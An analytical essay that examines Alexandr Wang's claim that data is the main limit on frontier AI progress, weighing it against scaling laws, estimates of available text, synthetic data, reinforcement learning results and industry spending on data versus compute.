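# Alexandr Wang's view that data is the main limit on frontier AI progress

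## What Wang claims about data

Alexandr Wang is an American technology executive who has argued for years that data limits what AI can do. In 2016, as a 19-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he founded Scale AI, a company that produces and labels training data for AI developers. He has led AI work at Meta since June 2025. Wang holds that AI progress rests on three pillars: compute (chips, with the power and data centers they need), algorithms and data. In 2024 he said data was the pillar in shortest supply.

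### How language models use data

The claim mostly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models process text in units called tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Developers train them in two phases. In pre-training, which uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it in something close to a download of the public internet. This gives it broad knowledge but little practical use. Post-training makes it useful with a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of worked examples to imitate, human ratings and scored tasks.

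The best-known post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two answers to a question, such as where to go in Florence, and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train the model towards the sort of answer people prefer. Wang gave this example in technology analyst Ben Thompson's *An Interview with Scale AI CEO Alex Wang About the Data Pillar* (2024), and called the method naive, though in some ways still the state of the art. He contrasted it with process supervision, an OpenAI technique in which the model writes out its reasoning on a mathematics problem and an expert marks the step where it goes wrong. The expert must be able to do the calculation, and such people are harder to recruit than people who can choose between two travel tips.

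### The claim from 2022 to 2025

Wang was interested in data before the boom in language models. As a student he built a program to recognise emotions in photographs of faces by using a new data set with tutorial code for a different image task. It easily beat the other methods for the problem, and he concluded that the data had done the programming. In a January 2022 talk at Stanford, excerpted in Stanford eCorner's *Data Is the New Code* (2022), he recalled expecting data to become a "critical almost pillar" of AI. But he started a company because able people were already working on chips and algorithms, while hardly anyone was working on data. This is a slightly different argument, since an input can be neglected without being the most important one.

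Wang developed the stronger claim over a few weeks in 2024. On 21 May, in *Scale's Series F*, Wang (2024) announced that Scale had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $13.8 billion. He set out the three pillars and then asked whether AI would run out of data. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute, imply that the need for data grows exponentially as models get bigger. Wang's answer was "data abundance", which he called a choice and not the default. He made the same argument the next day on the No Priors podcast, in *The Data Foundry for AI with Alexandr Wang from Scale* (2024), where he treated data as one of the main bottlenecks between GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and some future GPT-10.

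By June the wording was blunter. The show notes for the 12 June episode of The Twenty Minute VC (2024), a venture capital podcast, list a question about why data is, in the host's words, "the single largest bottleneck" to model performance. Eight days later Wang told Thompson that AI chief executives had discussed at a dinner whether they would run out of compute, power or data first, and that the consensus was data. He also called one kind of data "the biggest barrier to AI progress today". In ChinaTalk's *Scale’s Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*, he said that the field was "fundamentally bottlenecked" by the production of new data and of simulated environments in which models can practise. That interview is undated but comes from about the same weeks, since Wang refers to Apple's recent announcement of Apple Intelligence.

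Wang's emphasis changed with the setting. On 24 September 2024, the venture capital firm a16z published *Unlocking AI's Future* (George and Wang, 2024), a conversation between Wang and one of its partners. Wang said that the path for compute was clear, that algorithms needed a lot of innovation, and that the easily available data had run out. He expected research to matter more in the next phase than in the previous one, which fits poorly with the view that data alone limits progress.

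In spring 2025, Wang made a strong and a moderate version of the case within a month. In *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (2025), his written testimony of 9 April to a committee of the US House of Representatives, he predicted that the country that wins on data "will almost certainly win the AI race". On 1 May he spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's transcript, *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), shows that he called data the raw material for intelligence but described AI as "a three-variable equation". He cited the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which he thought had caught up with American models using far less compute, helped by better algorithms as well as by data.

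### The argument step by step

Wang defined the "data wall" for ChinaTalk as the realisation that developers have used almost all the data on the internet, which took people decades to write, and that the internet adds new data very slowly. He told Thompson that developers would run out by 2027 or 2028 even if they trained on everything humans have ever written, including the rubbish they now filter out.

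Wang also claims that the most valuable data was never on the internet. A developer who wants a model to do a financial analyst's job can obtain the analyst's spreadsheets, but very little of the thinking behind them. Wang found the same gap for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Nobody had recorded what an agent should do when it gets stuck, how it should correct its own errors or which tool it should use. People combine tools all day without recording how they do it. In the conversation with George, Wang said that leading models in 2024 could use one tool but failed badly when they had to look something up, write a short program and then draw a chart.

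The shortage of ordinary text is separate from the shortage of recorded expert reasoning. Even if ordinary text lasted for decades, it would still lack the analyst's reasoning. A complete archive of expert reasoning would also do little for a developer who needed trillions more tokens for pre-training. Evidence that developers are running out of internet text therefore supports only the first step of Wang's argument.

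Wang's argument that missing records limit progress depends mostly on a further premise, that nearly any ability a developer wants to train "requires data that reflects those capabilities". If a model could learn the ability from general text and more compute, or by trial and error, it would not matter much that nobody had written down the analyst's thoughts. Wang's main evidence was how models had progressed since GPT-4. He told ChinaTalk that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022 and that by mid-2024 no newly pre-trained model massively outperformed it. He attributed the gains to post-training, which uses expert data, and said they were large enough that the GPT-3.5 of 2024 was better than GPT-4 had been at its release.

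That record fits his premise but does not establish it, because post-training changes the algorithm along with the data. Wang said researchers disagreed about what post-training does. Some believed it only brings out abilities already present after pre-training, while others believed it could take GPT-4 much of the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual work a person can. He thought events had so far favoured the second view. But his reason was that a GPT-4 trained to solve graduate-level mathematics would probably already have the intrinsic capability to do almost anything. If so, a modest amount of data might bring out that ability, and the shortage would be milder than he suggested.

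Wang concludes from these premises that someone has to produce the missing data deliberately. He calls it frontier data: experts' reasoning and decisions, records of agents at work, and difficult code, mathematics and science. He thought synthetic data, which models generate, could help, but doubted that it could advance the frontier by itself.

### Remedies and a national data reserve

Wang proposed the same programme in the funding post and again with George. Developers should make data more complex, which means moving from internet text to frontier data. They should also make much more of it, by capturing more of what people do at work and by producing what he calls hybrid data, in which a model does part of the work and a human expert guides or corrects it. For a hard question of ethics, for example, the model writes a draft, and the expert criticises it over several rounds and then edits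 the result. This takes far less time than writing from scratch. Finally, developers should measure models more exactly, so that they can establish precisely what a model cannot do and order data to fit. The industry's habit had been to add a lot of data and see how good the model became. In Arm's *Tech Unheard Episode 5*, an interview with the company's chief executive, Wang said that he saw no ceiling on how much new data people could produce.

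Wang also called for public action on data. In 2024 he suggested to ChinaTalk a "national AI data repository" to which the many PhDs in the United States would volunteer their expertise. Leading labs and universities would both use it, giving academics without large stocks of chips a way to contribute. The National AI Data Reserve he proposed to Congress in April 2025 was instead mainly a central store of government data for the agencies' own AI programs. He asked Congress to have all government data made usable by AI systems, to fund shared infrastructure, and to consider tax credits or partnerships to encourage private companies to build up their own data.

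Only the 2024 version directly addresses the shortage Wang describes, since it would get experts to write down reasoning that nobody has recorded. The reserve would mostly organise data that agencies already hold. It might well help the government adopt AI, but official records do not obviously contain much of the thinking of analysts or mathematicians. Part of the testimony also fits poorly with its own thesis. Wang judged that China led on data, the United States led on compute, and the two were level on algorithms, yet he called the race neck and neck, so China's lead in data had evidently not decided it.

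### Three readings of the claim

Across these interviews Wang moves between three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that data is necessary, because a model will not acquire an ability without data that shows it. The second is that the pillars have to grow together. He told ChinaTalk that "you need all the pillars to come up together". The third is that data is now the scarcest input. Only the third claim makes data the binding constraint, meaning the input that limits progress today and whose increase would help most.

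Let a model's capability be Q = f(C, D, A), where C is compute, D is data and A is the quality of the algorithms. Necessity is the claim that without relevant data Q stays near zero, whatever C and A are. Joint growth is the claim that if developers increase C while D and A stay fixed, each additional unit of C raises Q by less than the one before. Scarcity is the claim that the next dollar raises Q more if spent on data than if spent on compute or on research into algorithms. For data and compute, this means (∂Q/∂D)/p_D is larger than (∂Q/∂C)/p_C, where p is the price of a unit of each input. Necessity and joint growth can both be true while scarcity is false, because a developer with plenty of data and little compute may still gain more by buying compute.

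The claim that data is necessary is the hardest of the three to refute, partly because "data" can be defined so broadly. The natural counterexample would be a model that masters a skill through practice alone, with no human record to learn from. But Wang counts building practice environments as part of the data problem, because human experts have to design them. If everything a model learns from is data, the claim is true by definition and doesn't help developers decide what to buy. To keep it testable, one has to ask how much recorded human work a given ability took and whether that amount is falling.

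The joint-growth reading, that data and compute must grow together, is best tested by what happens when developers increase only one of them. Wang observed that no newly pre-trained model had far surpassed GPT-4 by mid-2024. This would support the reading if developers had in fact used much more compute in the meantime. Long, steady gains from compute alone, on a fixed stock of data, would count against it. At CSIS, Wang said that OpenAI got from the first GPT to GPT-3 by putting more data and more compute into the same algorithm, which supports this reading and not the stronger one. He likewise said in the interview with Arm that models will always need more of both.

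The scarcity reading requires comparing data with other inputs, which Wang seldom does. It would gain support if labs had chips sitting idle because they lacked useful training data, or if spending a given sum on expert data improved a model more than spending it on compute. It would lose support if developers kept getting large gains from more compute or better methods on the data they already had, or if they were rationing chips while usable data went unused. The dinner-table consensus is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question was which input would run out first, and an input that will run out in 2028 may not be holding anyone back in 2024. The prediction to Congress is a separate claim, because data could decide a race between two countries with similar chips and algorithms even if compute limited how fast both progressed.

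Wang offered one checkable test of his view. He told Thompson that Scale's revenue was about 1% of that of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, because labs spent most of their budgets on compute. If data was the biggest problem, he reasoned, its share of spending would slowly rise, as when an investor rebalances a portfolio. This prediction applies the scarcity reading to lab budgets. The 1% figure is a rough measure of data's share, since it compares one data supplier with one chip maker and leaves out what labs spend on data elsewhere. Budget shares can also mislead, because a scarce input can cost less than a plentiful one. A lasting shift of spending towards data would still be some evidence for his view.

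### Wang's commercial interest

The same forecast was also a case for investing in Scale, which sold the data Wang said the world was short of. He told Thompson that Scale aimed to be "Nvidia for data" and that even 5% or 10% of AI budgets would make an incredible growth story. The Twenty Minute VC expected Scale's annual recurring revenue to reach $1.4 billion by the end of 2024. Wang's recommendations for better measurement and a national reserve would also have enlarged markets in which Scale already worked, since it tested models and prepared military data for the US government.

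Wang had a financial interest in this view, but he went into the data business because he already thought data mattered, years before there was a chatbot industry to sell to. The work gave him an unusually close view of what AI developers wanted. Scale took part in OpenAI's first experiments with RLHF, on GPT-2. By 2025 its customers included Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and Wang testified that it had paid its contributors nearly $500 million in 2024. Spending of that size suggests that AI developers found the data useful.

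But Wang saw the labs' needs as a data supplier. Labs went to Scale for data and to Nvidia for chips, and by Wang's own account they spent far more on chips. His firsthand experience is good evidence that developers needed expert data and would pay for it, but much weaker evidence that they needed data more than compute. The chief executives at the dinner were better placed to compare the two, and most of them presumably had no data to sell. However, Wang named none of them, and their view is reported only by him.

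## The supply of internet text and the use of synthetic data

In November 2024, the host of the Cerebral Valley AI Summit, a San Francisco meeting of about 350 founders and investors, asked Wang whether language models had stopped improving. "It seems to be the case that we've hit a wall on pre-training," he answered, but he added that AI progress as a whole had not stalled. According to Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, disagreed later that day. Amodei, who had helped document the scaling laws, said he had seen nothing out of line with the previous ten years and no reason to expect a slowdown.

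Both men expected models to improve and disagreed only about whether training larger models on more internet text was still worthwhile. Others shared Wang's view. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off, and CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* mentions leaks suggesting the same at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two former OpenAI employees told Fortune (2025) that the company had intended a model called Orion to become GPT-5. The Information had reported in November that OpenAI was struggling to make Orion much better than GPT-4.

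These reports do not explain why the gains had shrunk. A shortage of text is one possibility, but Ali Ghodsi of the software company Databricks told the same summit that cost made ever-bigger models impractical whether or not progress had stalled. Judging Wang's explanation requires knowing how much text a larger model needs and how much exists.

### Why more compute needs more text

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind studied how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between a bigger model and more text. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they varied model size at each of nine fixed levels of compute. At each level, the error fell and then rose as models got bigger,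 because the same compute trains a bigger model on less text. The lowest-error points implied that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. Earlier work had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text.

DeepMind then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

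The Chinchilla rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Substituting N = D/20 gives C = 0.3D², or D = √(C/0.3). A run of 10^26 operations therefore requires about 18 trillion tokens and a model of about 0.9 trillion parameters. Ten times the compute requires about 3.2 (√10) times as much text.

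The rule gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but developers often train a smaller model on more text because it is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Such overtraining requires more text for the same amount of compute. At 100 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 41 trillion tokens, compared with 18 trillion under the rule.

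### How much text there is

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They started from Google's index of about 250 billion web pages and assumed an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they put the indexed web at about 510 trillion tokens. They judged that developers could train on 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without much loss in performance. They then raised the total because a model can benefit from training on the same text more than once.

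The 300 trillion tokens therefore include repeated readings, and the amount of distinct text is more like 50 to 200 trillion tokens. By the Chinchilla rule, the full 300 trillion is enough for a training run of about 2.7 × 10^28 operations, while one pass through 100 trillion distinct tokens is enough for about 3 × 10^27. The blog Educating Silicon gave a lower estimate of 40 to 90 trillion tokens for English alone, even with more web crawling and some sources that are harder to obtain.

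| Text | Tokens | Training compute supported at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Training set of a GPT-4-class model (estimate) | 13 trillion | 5 × 10^25 |
| Usable English text, Educating Silicon | 40–90 trillion | 5 × 10^26 to 2.4 × 10^27 |
| Usable public text, low end, Villalobos and colleagues | 100 trillion | 3 × 10^27 |
| Usable public text, central estimate | 300 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 |
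| Usable public text, high end | 1,000 trillion | 3 × 10^29 |

In 2022, Epoch predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. Later studies found that carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated collections of books and papers, which multiplied the estimated stock by five. They also found that models could be trained on the same text more than once without much harm, which multiplied it by another two to five. Epoch's revised forecast was that developers would run out between 2026 and 2032, with a middle estimate of 2028, or 2027 if they overtrain moderately. Wang gave 2027 or 2028, although he was counting everything people have ever written. Better methods had enlarged the usable stock several times over in two years, so the supply of data depends partly on algorithms.

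By Epoch's estimates, Wang overstated the shortage in 2024. The largest models whose developers disclosed their data had trained on 12 to 15 trillion tokens, about a twentieth of Epoch's central estimate of the text supply. His claim is stronger if it is limited to good English text that developers could easily collect. A training run ten times the size of GPT-4's would need about 41 trillion tokens, which would use up all of the English text on the low estimate. Developers may well have begun to run short of the best text while plenty of usable text remained.

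The disappointing gains also have an explanation that requires no shortage at all. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a model's error, or loss, with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the part of language that no model could predict, and the other two terms are the error from using too small a model and too little text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses a value of about 0.35 for both exponents. At that value, ten times the compute, split between model size and text as the rule recommends, removes about a third of the avoidable error, and the next tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left. So Amodei could be right that the scaling laws still held, and Sutskever could also be right that scaling was producing less visible improvement for the money.

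Wang's evidence for a wall does not distinguish between these explanations. In June 2024 he pointed out that Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue had risen from about $5 billion to more than $20 billion while no model had clearly surpassed GPT-4, according to 20VC's *Scale's Alex Wang on Why Data Not Compute is the Bottleneck* (2024). But chip sales measure spending by the whole industry, including on chips that run models for users, rather than the size of any single training run. A lab could also hardly have finished a model by June using chips it received that spring.

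After reaching the limit, developers could still improve models for a while by making them larger and training them on the same text, which shrinks the A/N^α term and leaves B/D^β unchanged. If the two exponents are equal, the two terms are equal at the Chinchilla optimum, so even an infinitely large model could only halve the avoidable error. Halving it by increasing both model size and text takes about 50 times the compute. Villalobos and colleagues similarly found that enlarging the model alone could match the gain from about 100 times the compute, after which a bigger model would hardly help.

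### Whether synthetic data is a one-time bump

Wang told ChinaTalk that synthetic data is mostly "a one-time bump" on top of real data. He said a developer might triple the supply with synthetic data, but would then be repeating the same content without adding information.

Tripling the supply of text would support nine times the compute, or 2.4 × 10^29 operations instead of 2.7 × 10^28, because compute grows with the square of the data. But Epoch found that the data sets of notable language models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2010. At that pace, developers would use up the tripled supply about 15 months later than the original one.

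Both figures assume that a model learns as much from a synthetic token as from a fresh one. If a synthetic token is worth a fraction w of a fresh token, tripling the supply with synthetic tokens supports (1 + 2w)² times the compute. That is nine times when w is 1, four times when w is one half, and 2.25 times when w is one quarter.

Repetition gives a first estimate of w. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), whose results Villalobos and colleagues used, fitted a scaling law to models that had read the same text several times. They found that repeating text, or adding computer code, could make up for cutting the text budget by as much as 75%. Repetition could raise the effective size of a data set by a factor of 3 to 15 at most, with each pass adding less than the last. Epoch capped the factor at five because going further would take wastefully many passes. Its figure of 300 trillion tokens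 already includes this gain. Some of the benefit of merely rewording the same pages is probably the same gain counted again, so nine times the compute is an optimistic figure for that method.

Training on a model's own output can also do harm. Shumailov and colleagues (2023) found that when models train on the output of earlier models, generation after generation, the results become more uniform and less realistic, which researchers call model collapse. Simple statistics can produce the same effect. Suppose someone estimates a bell curve from 100 measurements, draws 100 new ones from the estimated curve, and repeats the process. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance shrinks by 1% per round on average, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is about 37% of the original, with rare cases disappearing first.

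Later studies, including one by Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), found that mixing human text with the generated text reduces model collapse. Labs can easily do this, since they still have the original internet text. More varied training data also helps. Collapse is therefore a poor reason to expect synthetic data to fail. But even when synthetic data does no harm, it may add much less knowledge per token than new human text.

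Wang's view is weakest where a program can check a model's output. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and its AlphaGeometry trained entirely on synthetic geometry problems. The program discards wrong answers, and the model can attempt harder problems as it improves, so each round may add something new. This also made reinforcement learning a separate source of progress. Ordinary prose has no such check, and Villalobos and colleagues judged it unclear whether the success with synthetic data would carry over.

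People can't simply write the missing text either. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's models alone reportedly generated about half that amount a year in 2024. Wang's hybrid data is a compromise between human and synthetic text, in which experts correct a model's output. 20VC compares the expert's job to that of a safety driver in a self-driving car. The corrections add information that the model lacked, which answers Wang's objection to purely synthetic data. But experts' time still limits the quantity, so hybrid data is a more plausible remedy for post-training than for a shortage of trillions of tokens.

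### JPMorgan's 150 petabytes

Wang also thought that companies had large amounts of unused data. According to the notes in Deciphr AI's *Why Data Not Compute is the Bottleneck to Foundation Model Performance*, he gave the example of the bank JPMorgan, which held 150 petabytes (150 million gigabytes) of internal data, while OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on less than one petabyte from the internet.

JPMorgan's data may be much less useful for training a language model than its size suggests. At four bytes per token, the estimated 13 trillion tokens of a GPT-4-class model come to about 0.05 petabytes, so the bank has nearly 3,000 times as much data, an even bigger difference than Wang suggested. But if the bank's data were all plain text, it would amount to 37,500 trillion tokens, about twelve times Epoch's estimate for the whole web, including the parts that search engines cannot reach. Most of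 it must therefore be something other than human prose, presumably transaction records, system logs, images and copies. Such data may be very useful for detecting fraud and still teach a language model little about reasoning.

Wang himself made a more modest case three months later. He told George and Wang's readers that much company data is "probably not super relevant" to transforming a business, though some is "hyper-valuable". His example was wealth management, where a bank's records of past dealings with clients cover work that hardly appears on the internet. He added that companies struggle to use their data because it is badly organised, even after paying consultants tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to move it. In the June interview he had described the gain from mining existing data as a one-time benefit, as he had with synthetic data.

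Developers also lack access to much of the data that exists. SiliconANGLE's *How Jamie Dimon becomes Sam Altman's biggest competitor* (2025) argues that JPMorgan's data will never reach outside models through the internet, and that this makes it valuable to the bank. JPMorgan could use it to adapt a model for its own staff without adding to the data OpenAI or Google can train on. Private messages and closed social networks present the same problem on a larger scale. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that including them could bring the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They doubted that developers could use most of this text, because of privacy law, its lower quality and the number of competing owners.

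### Pre-training in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. In a later talk about the project, its researchers said that data had replaced compute as the main bottleneck, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers. Their statement supports Wang's view more directly than the dinner he described to Thompson, because they had trained one of the largest models.

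Google also evidently improved pre-training despite a data limit. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author of the Chinchilla study, became a pre-training lead for Gemini 3, which Google released in late 2025. Brapodd's *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead* (2025), which describes his December podcast interview, reports a shift from an era of "infinite data" to a data-limited one, in which selecting and measuring data matter as much as volume. It also attributes big improvements to both better pre-training and better post-training.

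Some researchers doubted that the limit had been reached. According to gdymind's notes from the 2025 NeurIPS research conference, a speaker who discussed Gemini's training did not "quite buy" that pre-training data was running out, because Gemini used only part of the available video. But Epoch estimated that all video was equivalent to only about 1,350 trillion text tokens, and judged that video and images together would not prevent a shortage.

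After Gemini 3.5 Flash launched in 2026, Google's Gemini leaders discussed how much more their models might learn from the same text. One of them estimated that a language model needs about a thousand times as much data as a person to reach roughly similar abilities (*Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, transcript by The Transcript Desk). A person might hear a billion words in a lifetime, while a model trains on trillions. Another objected that evolution had in effect already pre-trained people. Even if the true ratio is much smaller, there is plenty of room for better algorithms to ease the shortage of text, as filtering and repetition did between 2022 and 2024.

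The evidence hardest to reconcile with Wang's claim of a wall in pre-training comes from his own laboratory. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026), Meta reported that it had rebuilt its pre-training over nine months. It fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and found that the new method reached the same capabilities as its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta credited changes to the model's architecture, the optimisation method and the selection of data, but did not separate their effects. The result shows that pre-training could still improve a great deal 17 months after Wang's remark, and Meta listed pre-training first among three ways it planned to scale its models. However, Meta did not report how many tokens the new method needs, so the result does not show that it can manage with less text.

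Meanwhile, developers have come much closer to having enough compute to use all the available text. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could perform about 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. If Microsoft put all that compute into one model, the Chinchilla rule would require about 110 trillion tokens. That is more than the highest estimate for English text and over a third of Epoch's central estimate, and overtraining would require even more. In *A Stargate for Data*, an undated post that appears to be from 2026, willdepue argues that developers are "now entering a data-limited regime" after years in which they had more text than chips could process. If that is right, Wang identified the shortage correctly but dated it about two years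 too early.

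## Expert data and training environments

In September 2024 Wang told George that "basically, no agent really works", and blamed this mainly on the lack of recorded examples. Two years later, agents could combine tools in fairly demanding jobs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a joint interview with Wang (Cheeky Pint, *Muse Wonder*, October 2026) that he used Muse, Meta's personal agent, as a mixed martial arts coach. Muse takes stills from the cameras in his gym, writes its own code to process them, and gives advice in the minute between rounds. Zuckerberg thought it had worked out for itself to use stills. Probably no one had recorded people doing this job for Muse to copy.

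Analysts mostly credit reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, for progress in frontier AI. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) attributed the rapid progress of reasoning models to it, and *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) called it the most important way to improve AI capabilities. How much expert work reinforcement learning needs depends on how it scores the attempts.

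### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check. Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The developer stores the answer, 400, where the model cannot access it. The model writes eight solutions, each with reasoning and a final number. A program checks only the final number and gives the solution a reward of 1 if it is 400 and 0 otherwise.

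The developer then compares the attempts with each other. One common method, group relative policy optimisation, gives attempt i the score

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r),

where r_i is its reward and sd is the standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right attempts score about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts slightly more likely and those in the wrong attempts slightly less likely. Over many problems, the model moves towards ways of reasoning that tend to end in correct answers, including ways that nobody showed it.

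If all eight attempts are right or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

Coding tasks use a set of tests instead of a stored answer. To learn to fix bugs, a model also needs an RL environment, which contains a working copy of the software, tools for reading and editing the files, and a program that runs the tests when the model finishes.

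### Reasoning without written examples

The Chinese developer DeepSeek ran the main early test of whether models need experts to write out their reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model, without first training it on worked solutions. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and adherence to a format that separated the reasoning from the answer, but it did not reward any particular style of reasoning.

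DeepSeek measured progress on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. On the 2024 problems, R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised it to 86.7%. OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024 had averaged 74.4%. R1-Zero also learned to write longer solutions and review its own steps without the expert marking of individual steps that Wang had described to Thompson.

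R1-Zero still relied partly on human reasoning, because its pre-training data included a great deal of mathematics. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that pre-trained models could match or beat their reinforcement-trained versions given enough attempts at each problem. This suggests that the reinforcement training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. R1-Zero's solutions were also hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. A small number of written examples still helped. DeepSeek began training the finished model, R1, on a few thousand readable worked examples, and the average AIME score rose to 79.8%.

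Other researchers removed the human-written problems too. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had a model invent programming puzzles and then solve them. For example, it had to predict a program's output from a given input, and running the program showed whether it was right. The model was rewarded most for setting puzzles it rarely solved and not at all for those it never solved, which kept the puzzles hard but solvable. A seven-billion-parameter model gained about 10 percentage points on average across coding and mathematics tests. Its average score was slightly higher than those of comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. The researchers still decided what types of puzzle the model could set.

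By 2026, models were producing reasoning that no expert could have written out. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The models may well have trained on much expert mathematics, but they cannot have copied this proof, because nobody had one. If an ability "requires data that reflects those capabilities", as Wang said, that data need not include examples of the finished work.

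### Whether an environment is data

These results count against a general need for expert-written reasoning, one of Wang's main examples of frontier data in 2024. They fit better with his remark to ChinaTalk that a lack of simulated environments was also holding the field back. On No Priors in May 2024, he also said that "we don't have the environments" for models to learn to pursue vague goals over long periods. He made both statements months before R1-Zero, so he did not add environments to his claim in response to it.

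But if environments count as data, then so do DeepSeek's answer key and the program that checked the puzzles in *Absolute Zero*, and the claim becomes true by definition. It is more useful to ask how much expert time it takes to teach a model something new. Writing a worked solution for every example takes much more expert time than writing an answer key. People spent years building Lean and its library of mathematics, but a computer can now use them to check any number of proofs. Turning office work into training tasks takes much more effort, because each task may need its own files, software and grading rules.

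Kan and colleagues report that Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, pays software engineers more than $400,000 a year and expects each of them to make one good task a week, which is about $8,000 in pay per task. Much of the time is spent making the task hard enough, since a strong model learns nothing from a task it always solves. The pressure to make tasks hard may also lead experts to make them artificial. Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval, an OpenAI test of office work, for a request of more than 1,000 words to plan an itinerary. A real assistant would have to find most of those details in emails and messages.

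Some observers believe that environments largely determine which abilities improve. *Trust me bro just one more RL scale up* (2025) attributes a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025 to better environments. willdepue goes further and argues that models would be as good at accounting and legal advice as at software if developers had equally broad training data for them. Models' greater skill at software fits this view, but it may also be due to how easily programs can test code. Easy testing is part of the reason software has so many environments, and it would help a model learn even from a modest number of tasks. To separate the two explanations, a developer would have to invest as heavily in accounting tasks as it has in code.

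### Spending on data and compute

AI developers now buy a lot of expert work. willdepue estimates that data vendors together take in about $7 billion a year, excluding work labs do themselves. According to Kan and colleagues, the three largest vendors (Mercor, Surge and Handshake) each have annual recurring revenue above $1 billion. Experts logged about 2.5 million hours on Mercor's platform in the second quarter of 2026, and average pay there had recently passed $100 an hour. At that rate, Mercor's experts earn about $1 billion a year.

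Spending on compute is far larger than spending on data. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta alone expected capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. The entire estimated market for data is about 5% of Meta's 2026 figure. The comparison is rough, because data centers last for years and Meta also uses its chips for advertising and recommendations.

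An input can be scarce even if it accounts for a small share of spending. Suppose a training run uses $95 million of compute and 1,000 tasks at $5,000 each, so the tasks make up 5% of the cost. If the run needs tasks and compute in fixed proportion, a developer that can find only 500 good tasks loses half the benefit, however many chips it adds. Buying a task also increases spending on compute, because the model has to attempt it many times.

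Prices and supply are better evidence. Kan and colleagues report that labs will pay more than $5,000 for one decent coding task, which suggests that good tasks are scarce. willdepue likewise thinks developers are running out of difficult tasks. Yet supply has responded quickly to demand. Fleet, Mechanize and AfterQuery each reached about $100 million in annual recurring revenue when they were barely a year old. The start-up Prime Intellect has opened a hub for sharing environments, which Sequoia Capital describes in *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*.

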